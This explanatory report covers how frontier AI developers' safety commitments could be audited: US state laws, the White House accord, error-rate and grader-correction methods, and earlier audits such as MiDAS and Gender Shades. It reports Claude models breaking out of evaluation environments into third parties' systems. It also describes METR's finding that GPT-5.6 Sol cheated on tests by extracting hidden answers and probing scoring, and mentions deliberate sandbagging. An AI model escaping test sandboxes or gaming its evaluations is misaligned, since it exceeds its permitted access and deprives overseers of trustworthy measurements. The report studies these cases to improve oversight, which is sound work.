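# Auditing whether frontier AI developers keep their safety commitments

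## Safety commitments and what it means to audit them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety commitment is a public promise that one of these companies makes about a model's behaviour, its safeguards or the company's own procedures, whether voluntary or required by law. For example, a company may promise that a model will refuse to help someone build a weapon, or that staff will run certain tests before each release. Customers, insurers and legislators rely on these commitments but mostly cannot check them, because the company holds the evidence.

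Auditors have more practice with automated decision systems than with frontier models. These systems make or shape decisions about people, such as by flagging a benefit claim as possible fraud, scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending or shortlisting job applicants. Lawmakers already treat them as a separate category. SB 947, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, stops employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Auditors of these systems know how to measure error rates, compare outcomes between groups and obtain records. Whether any of these methods work for checking a frontier developer's promises depends first on what the promises are and what "audit" means.

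### What counts as an audit

In an audit, a party independent of the developer compares evidence with a stated claim or standard and reports a conclusion. An evaluation is narrower and consists of one or more tests of a model, such as sending a chatbot a thousand requests for malicious code and counting how many it fulfils. Verification means finding out whether one specific statement is true. A developer can commission dozens of evaluations without being audited, if nobody independent has checked whether the results match what the company promised.

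*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. "Evaluation" here includes judging an organisation as well as testing a model. The standards matter because a company can fully keep a weak promise. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most current third-party work does not meet this condition because it relies on public documents and products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

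Their definition also covers the whole company, not just the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request, thieves who copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can train the refusals away. Because developers change their systems constantly, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. They grade audits into four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor relies on the company's word.

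Several of the paper's more than forty authors have an interest in this proposal, because they work at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test developers' models and would be obvious candidates to do the auditing. The paper's vocabulary is still useful, whatever one thinks of the proposal. A bill in the US Senate moves in the same direction by defining "external artificial intelligence assurance" as an impartial evaluation by a nonaffiliated third party, with the verification of claims as one of its purposes.

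People use "audit" for arrangements that differ considerably in who controls them. In an internal check, the company's own staff do the work. They know the system best and have the most access, but they answer to managers with a launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. In a contracted review, the company brings in outsiders on terms that it negotiates and that are rarely public. It can therefore influence when the reviewers work, what they examine and what they publish. Voluntary outside testing can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, found problems in pre-release models that developers then fixed.

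In an independent audit, unlike a contracted review, the company does not control the conclusion. It may pay the auditor, but it cannot make payment depend on the findings or suppress findings it dislikes.

### Four kinds of claim

A commitment becomes a claim once someone restates it precisely enough for evidence to show it true or false. That evidence takes different forms, and most published commitments fall into one of four kinds.

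**How often a deployed model does something.** When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, 2.1 percent of the model's reasoning responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8 percent for its predecessor, o3. This kind of measure is the closest to a fraud detector's error rate. An auditor could draw a fresh sample and count again. The count would depend on how the grader (the person or model that decides whether an answer is a failure) interprets "deceptive", so the auditor would also have to examine the grader.

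The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required safeguards on sufficiently dangerous models to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic applied that standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A safeguard's average performance on ordinary traffic is almost no evidence that it meets this standard, because attackers choose their inputs. A single reusable trick can defeat the safeguard even if a million ordinary users never find it.

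**A developer may claim that a model is below a capability threshold.** Developers' safety frameworks, the written policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires, depend on such judgements. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its "High" threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A low test score does not prove that a model lacks a capability. The testers may have failed to draw it out or, as Brundage and colleagues add, the model may have performed badly on purpose.

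Some commitments require a company to follow a procedure. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 six companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. A signed and dated contract would be enough to verify that a company did so. Procedural claims are the easiest to verify but reveal the least about the model, since an auditor could confirm every meeting and signature without learning whether the safeguards work. Some are also worded loosely. The same companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, so a company that tries to meet that date and misses it has arguably kept its commitment.

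### Turning a promise into a claim

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement behind those December deadlines, contains a good example of a vague promise. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clauses, one of which commits each company to ensuring that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Nobody could audit that clause as written, because it is unclear whose intentions matter and whether a test environment counts. To turn it into an auditable claim, someone has to specify five things. The choices below are illustrative.

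| What to fix | One possible choice | What a looser choice lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A named model version with its tools and safeguards, both in public use and inside the company | Counting only the public product ignores test environments and internal use |
| The inputs | A random sample of sessions in which the model could run code or reach a network | Prompts that the company wrote for the purpose may look nothing like real use |
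| The definition of failure | Any connection to, login on or change to a machine outside a list approved before the task | "Harmful access" excuses a break-in that did no visible damage |
| The threshold | Fewer than one session in 100,000 | "Rarely" is compatible with any result |
| The period | 1 January to 31 March 2027, including every update in that time | A test on one day misses the update released the next |

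The first row matters more than it seems to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the clause to a series of disclosures made before the signing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into third parties' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Because all of these incidents happened during testing, a developer that defined "the system" as its public product could have every one of them happen again and still pass the audit.

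Setting the threshold also means deciding how many intrusions to tolerate. With ten million relevant sessions a month, a limit of one in 100,000 would allow close to a hundred intrusions a month. Read literally, the accord allows none. On that reading, a single confirmed intrusion refutes the claim, but no finite sample of clean sessions can prove it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics and criteria, because a company that picks its own test can pick an easy one. But the company can then fairly reply that it never promised what the auditor measured. The solution is for the developer to publish a precise version of its commitment before the audit begins. Few commitments come in that form, and no US frontier AI law described below prescribes all five elements.

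### Where commitments come from and who requires an audit

Governments first collected safety commitments from many frontier AI developers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in assessing risk, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

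Safety frameworks then became normal practice. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A New York State Assembly bill describes the practice as an industry norm but finds that not all developers disclose enough or do so consistently. That is the reasoning behind the American state laws, which make these voluntary frameworks compulsory.

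**California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.** SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both target developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but they set that policy themselves (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

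Besides the missing audit, critics object that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes both points in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It preferred the RAISE bill that New York's legislature had passed, because that bill required reasonable safety protocols. The state has since amended RAISE, and *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the amended law creates a perverse incentive. Developers violate the law if they break their own frameworks, so the developer that promises least runs the least risk. The argument is sound but incomplete, because an audit would strengthen this incentive by making it easier to detect when a developer breaks a precise promise.

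**Illinois' SB 315.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law to make large frontier developers undergo audits in July 2026. From 1 January 2028 each must hire an independent third party every year to judge whether it has "substantially complied" with the Act, which includes complying with its own framework. Latham & Watkins set out the terms:

- Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result.
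- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking.
- The report must describe material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the auditor's methods.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

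It is less clear how much of the report the state itself will see. Latham & Watkins write that the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted copy, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) says much the same. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says both receive the full report. The difference matters because a company would redact what it least wants examined.

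The framework must cover a list of topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models. A developer can still cover any of these topics superficially. It must also publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, so the public can see if it weakens its commitments, but the rule doesn't stop it from doing so. Only the Attorney General can sue, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company in the top tier, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. From January 2027, a year before audits become mandatory, developers may not materially misrepresent catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks.

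The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits which commitments it covers. The risk must be a foreseeable one that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as weapons assistance or loss of control. A commitment about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager falls outside this definition. California's SB 1119 partly fills that gap by requiring operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits.

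California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), anyone who conducts a covered AI audit in the state must register from 1 January 2029, may not review their own earlier work, and may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past twelve months. The laws also create a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed auditors. Developers have a reason to use them, because an audit can reduce legal liability for harm. An executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of embedding credentialed auditors on site at frontier companies.

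**Federal law.** The United States had no comprehensive AI statute in early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A future one could undo Illinois' audit duty before it starts. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would require independent audits, but as introduced it would also bar states from imposing new third-party auditing obligations on developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*), but she has not released the full text. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). New York has a pending bill that would add third-party verification to its own law.

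Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test their models themselves, including adversarially, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine these providers. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show compliance. Its safety chapter commits signatories to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched and found nobody qualified. These evaluators assess the model but do not audit whether the company kept its promises.

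**The White House Accord.** President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It has four layers: the company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment; an internal team checks that the controls work; an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks that they work; and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. An analysis in the National Law Review lists what it omits: auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods, reporting requirements and any duty to publish. Illinois' statute addresses most of these points, though sometimes loosely. Under the accord, a company can choose and pay its auditor, agree on the scope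 of the audit and keep the report private.

The accord may still be enforceable to some extent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the accord, notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, might act against a company that breaks a public promise. But vague clauses are a problem here too. Cato asks which agency or document would determine whether internal controls are "robust", and a regulator that cannot establish what a company promised will struggle to show that the company broke its promise.

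Illinois has the only American statute that will require frontier developers as a class to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The first audits are more than a year away, and in them auditors will check compliance largely against documents the developers wrote.

Even when a claim is well drafted, auditors of frontier models face a problem that auditors of automated decision systems rarely do. A benefit-fraud detector either flags a benefit claim or does not. The agency keeps a file on each case, often with the result of a later investigation, so an auditor can compare the flags with the results and count the mistakes. A frontier model may return an essay, a diagnosis, a working program or a series of actions on somebody else's computer. There is no fixed list of outputs to check it against, and for most answers nobody records whether harm followed. It is therefore unclear how much of the auditor's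 method still applies.

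## Measuring how often a system errs

To measure how often an automated decision system errs, an auditor establishes the right answers for a batch of its decisions, which is most of the work, and then counts the decisions that don't match.

### From cases to error rates

Suppose an auditor wants to know how well a program detects fraud among benefit claims. She starts by defining the decision. One case is one claim, the program either flags it or lets it through, and "fraud" means that the claimant took money they were not owed and intended to deceive. She then draws cases at random from all the claims in the period, including those the program let through. Investigators work out the right answer for each case from wage records, employers and the claimant, without knowing what the program decided, so that its verdict cannot sway theirs. The auditor can then sort every case into a two-by-two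 table. With invented numbers for 10,000 claims, it might look like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Let through | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

- The **false positive rate** is the share of honest claims that the program flagged: 490 / 9,800, or 5 percent.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of fraudulent claims that it missed: 40 / 200, or 20 percent.
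- **Precision** is the share of flagged claims that really were fraudulent: 160 / 650, or about 25 percent.

This program seldom flags an honest claimant, but three out of four people it flags are honest, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to one. Anyone who quotes "the error rate" of such a system has to say whether they mean the share of honest claimants who are flagged or the share of flagged claimants who are honest.

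Each rate is an estimate from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. A common approximation for a 95 percent interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of cases). The false negative rate above comes from only 200 fraudulent claims, so its interval is wide, from about 14.5 to 25.5 percent. The false positive rate comes from 9,800 honest claims, and its interval runs from 4.6 to 5.4 percent. (The approximation breaks down when a sample contains no errors at all, which needs separate treatment.)

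The sampling step also determines which rates the auditor can compute. If she has only the flagged cases, she can compute precision but not the other two rates, because she has no count of missed frauds and no total for honest claims.

### MiDAS: reopening the files

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud detector of this kind, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), from October 2013 to August 2015. The program identified fraud and imposed penalties, often with no human involved. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). After Sander Levin, a member of Congress, asked for an inquiry, the state re-examined 22,427 of them. The Associated Press (2017) reported that reviewers overturned 20,965 of these fraud findings, or 93 percent, and upheld the rest.

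Michigan Public accurately reported in its headline that 93 percent of the findings were wrong. This is the share of flagged cases that were wrong, not the false positive rate, so the program's precision was about 7 percent.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the agency's final count for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and reviewers reversed 85 percent of them. In the other 22,589, the computer had flagged the case and referred it to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44 percent. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, put the total at 43,928 overturned findings, about 70 percent of the cases reviewed.

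The drop from 93 to 85 percent shows a limit of confidence intervals. With 22,427 cases, the interval around the first figure extends only about 0.3 points either side, and the final figure is far outside it. The formula accounts only for chance variation in random sampling. Either the first batch differed from the later cases or the reviewers changed their standard.

The program did not refer cases to investigators at random, so the referred cases could have been stronger from the start. The difference between 85 and 44 percent therefore doesn't establish that investigators halved the program's mistakes, though they may have.

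**What a reversal meant.** The agency had to decide what counted as an error, and its choices affected the result considerably. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 findings in the cases with some staff involvement, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the reasons:

- In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and inferred that the person worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.
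- In 15 percent, staff reached the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5 percent, the agency had received the relevant information after it made the decision.
- In 5 percent, it had never overpaid the claimant at all, so there could be no fraud.
- In 0.5 percent, the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

In the wage-averaging cases, reviewers reversed the fraud finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of those reversals therefore mean only that fraud couldn't be proved, not that the claimant was innocent. That is the right standard for punishing someone, but it makes the program look worse than setting unresolved cases aside would. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency added in its August report that in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS would have done much better if judged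 only on detecting overpayments.

The review had two gaps as an audit. First, the agency checked its own decisions, although it did so under outside pressure and reached an embarrassing result. Second, the published figures cover only flagged cases, so nobody can compute a false positive or false negative rate from them. If honest claimants had filed, say, a million claims in those two years, the roughly 34,000 reversed computer-only findings would amount to a false positive rate of only 3.4 percent, which a vendor could have quoted truthfully.

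### Gender Shades: building the answers from outside

Michigan could reopen its files because it held them, but an auditor with no access to records has to build a set of cases with known answers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did this for three commercial products that labeled photographs of faces "male" or "female". The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The companies' documentation did not report how the products performed on existing tests of this task.

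The two researchers suspected that existing test sets hid errors because most of the faces in them were light-skinned (79.6 percent in one widely used set and 86.2 percent in another). So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers and a third annotator recorded each person's gender based on name, title and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type using a six-point medical scale, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through each product and counted how often its output differed from the recorded gender.

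| Share of people misclassified | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

(The paper's tables label the share classified correctly "positive predictive value", the usual name for precision. The counts only add up if it is the share of each group that the product got right.)

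About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7 percent error rate for that group has an interval of roughly 29 to 40 percent. Even the bottom of that range is far above the company's average. Because the European portraits tended to be sharper, Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality could explain the gap by looking only at South Africa, where the images were good and the members' skin types varied most. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women there was 33.1 percent.

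A system's overall error rate can depend heavily on the mix of cases in the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of one older test set and 21.3 percent of the new one. If IBM's error rate for each group carried over to different photographs, the same product would have an overall error rate of about 5 percent with the older set's mix, instead of 12 percent with the new one's. A company could therefore report a low error rate without falsifying anything.

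*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. The three companies named in the original audit had all released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The new audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent. This suggests that public naming pushed the three companies to improve, but nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much their systems changed over the same period.

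The researchers had kept the portraits private between the two audits, which matters because a company with the test photographs can train its product on them. The second audit also shows how quickly a measured error rate goes out of date.

In both audits, documents could usually settle which answer was correct. With a chatbot's replies, somebody has to judge.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

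On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Later that month OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that answers that fell short of its standard had become 65 to 80 percent less common. It supported the estimate with measurements on real traffic, automated tests and clinicians' ratings.

| Topic | Answers that passed the automated test, before and after | Change in substandard answers in real traffic | Change in undesired answers as rated by clinicians |
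|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | −65% | −39% (677 answers) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | −65% | −52% (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | −80% | −42% (507 answers) |

The figures from real traffic matter most to users, but they are relative reductions, not error rates. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 20 percent to 7 percent or from 0.2 percent to 0.07 percent, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates.

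Relevant conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so an auditor drawing messages at random would need about ten million to find a thousand of them. The company instead uses a detection system, and acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose a detector run on those ten million messages catches 90 percent of the relevant ones and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 900 relevant messages and about 10,000 irrelevant ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged messages would be relevant. The model probably handles most of the irrelevant ones well, which lowers the measured failure rate, and bad answers in conversations the detector misses are not counted. These errors distort a before-and-after comparison less, as long as the company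 used the same detector both times.

**Automated tests.** Each test consisted of more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. The 92 percent score therefore does not mean that 8 percent of people showing signs of psychosis get a bad answer, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way. Part of the jump from 27 to 92 percent may also come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A model is almost certain to do badly on a collection of its own failures, and a different model of equal quality would probably score higher.

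The two documents also define failure differently. The announcement reports the share of answers "compliant with our desired behaviors". The addendum gives nearly identical scores for mental health and emotional reliance (0.926 and 0.976), but describes them as the share of answers with no content that OpenAI's policies disallow, which is a much easier standard to meet. A reply that overlooks a hint about suicide and changes the subject contains no disallowed content but is plainly not what OpenAI wants. If these are the same tests, as the scores suggest, an auditor would need to know which standard the grader applied.

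**Clinicians' ratings.** Psychiatrists and psychologists from a network that OpenAI assembled compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5, so the two sets of improvements are not comparable. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. In roughly one case out of four, the rating depended on which clinician gave it.

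In May 2026 OpenAI described a further change, "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that only becomes clear over time. OpenAI reported that in internal testing, everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries. Risk that builds up across many messages complicates the first step of any audit, choosing what to grade. Grading single replies isn't enough, because each reply can look acceptable while the conversation as a whole goes badly.

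To repeat the October 2025 measurement, an outsider would need:

- a random sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed, including some that the detector did not flag;
- the written definitions of acceptable and unacceptable answers;
- the grading model and its instructions, along with human labels to check it against;
- the exact model versions, and the rules by which ChatGPT switches sensitive conversations to a different model;
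- the failure rates before and after the update, and not just the ratio between them.

OpenAI has published none of these in full. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that companies publish evaluation results but often give few details on how they reached them. An outsider could still copy the Gender Shades approach by writing a few hundred conversations, running them through ChatGPT and paying clinicians to grade the replies blind. This would produce an independent failure rate for those conversations, but not for real users' conversations, because nobody outside the company knows what those look like.

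### When the grader is wrong

Each of these audits needed a source of correct answers. Michigan's reviewers reopened files, and Gender Shades relied on names, titles and a dermatologist. A test with thousands of chatbot replies usually uses another language model as the grader, because people are too slow and expensive. The grader's mistakes then become part of the measured error rate.

Language models can make large errors when used as graders. In a test described in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, 14 language models recognised valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25 percent of the time. *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that such graders can have systematic biases that vary with the type of response, the scoring method and the subject.

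A grader controlled by the developer may also overstate how much a model has improved. OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach its model how to respond and to track how well it does, which makes sense for product development. But a model trained this way may get better at satisfying the guide's wording without helping people any more than before, and a grader that follows the same guide would not detect this.

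The usual safeguard is to have people label some of the answers and check how often the grader agrees with them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* calls for third-party evaluators to do this on a representative sample. (The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave.) The comparison measures the grader's **sensitivity**, which is the share of real failures it catches, and its **specificity**, which is the share of acceptable answers it passes.

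With these, an auditor can correct the measured rate. The grader's count of failures consists of the real failures it caught plus the acceptable answers it wrongly failed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model graders. The correction works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the grader does better than chance.

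Suppose a grader marks 3 percent of answers as failures, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The true failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1 percent. Out of 10,000 answers, about 114 are real failures, and the grader catches 102 of them. It also wrongly fails 198 of the 9,886 acceptable answers, or 2 percent. About two thirds of the 300 reported failures are therefore grader mistakes, even though it grades about 98 percent of all answers correctly.

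When failures are rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.99, the same 3 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 2.2 percent, and if it were 0.97, the true rate would be zero. An auditor therefore has to know the specificity very precisely, which takes a lot of human labelling.

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the auditor estimated the grader's accuracy from 500 acceptable answers and 100 failures, all labelled by people, and the grader then marked 3 percent of 10,000 answers as failures, a naive interval would run from 2.7 to 3.3 percent. The corrected interval runs from zero to about 2.4 percent, so the two do not overlap. With 5,000 labelled acceptable answers instead of 500, the corrected interval narrows to roughly 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Grading a million more answers by machine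 would hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty is about the grader's accuracy.

The correction can also raise a failure rate. OpenAI's automated test found 8 percent of answers about psychosis and mania unacceptable, but neither of its two documents reports the grader's sensitivity or specificity. If the grader were as lenient as the ones AICET tested, with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96, the true rate would be about 19 percent. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's grader is that poor, and AICET's models had a different task, but readers can't rule it out without the two numbers.

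The formula assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on the test answers as on the human-labelled ones. That assumption can fail after a developer trains a model against the grader, because the remaining failures will tend to be ones the grader misses. If sensitivity in the example fell from 0.90 to 0.50 without the auditor noticing, the true rate would be 2.1 percent instead of the reported 1.1 percent. The auditor should therefore label fresh answers for every new model version. The formula also treats the human labels as correct. If clinicians disagree about a quarter of the answers, the corrected rate is an estimate of how often a typical clinician would object, which may be the best anyone can do.

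### When the definition of failure decides the result

Even a perfect grader needs a rule for what counts as a failure, and in a difficult case the choice of rule can affect the result more than anything else. The nonprofit METR (2026) had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

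The model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

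| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

One can make a case for each rule. A customer who wants working software would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might not, though exploiting a bug in a test is weak evidence that the model could have done the task properly. Excluding the attempts, though it sounds neutral, left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because any cheating it missed counted as a success.

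METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. The model would be well below that threshold if cheating counted as failure and well above it if cheating counted as success. If the cheating attempts were left out, the result would be inconclusive. To be precise, such a promise would therefore have to specify how cheating is scored.

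METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

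## Testing whether errors and outcomes differ between groups

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular group, as it did for darker-skinned women in the Gender Shades audit. Auditors of hiring tools, risk scores and advertising systems have several ways to look for such gaps. A frontier model would have a similar gap if, for example, a safeguard worked in English but failed in Zulu.

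### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a warehouse that only hires people who can lift 40 kilograms will turn away more women than men. US law does not automatically forbid this, because the employer can defend the requirement by showing that the job needs it. The employer only has to make that defense after someone has shown that the groups fare differently.

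The usual measure is the **impact ratio**, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, but it did not change the employment statute.

The four-fifths rule takes no account of sample size, so it can disagree with a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. Here are two invented employers:

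| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | About one in three |
| Large employer | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) | 2,750 of 5,000 (55%) | 0.92 | Less than one in a million |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but hiring two more women would have raised its ratio to 0.90. The large employer passes easily, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. An auditor should therefore report the ratio and the test result together.

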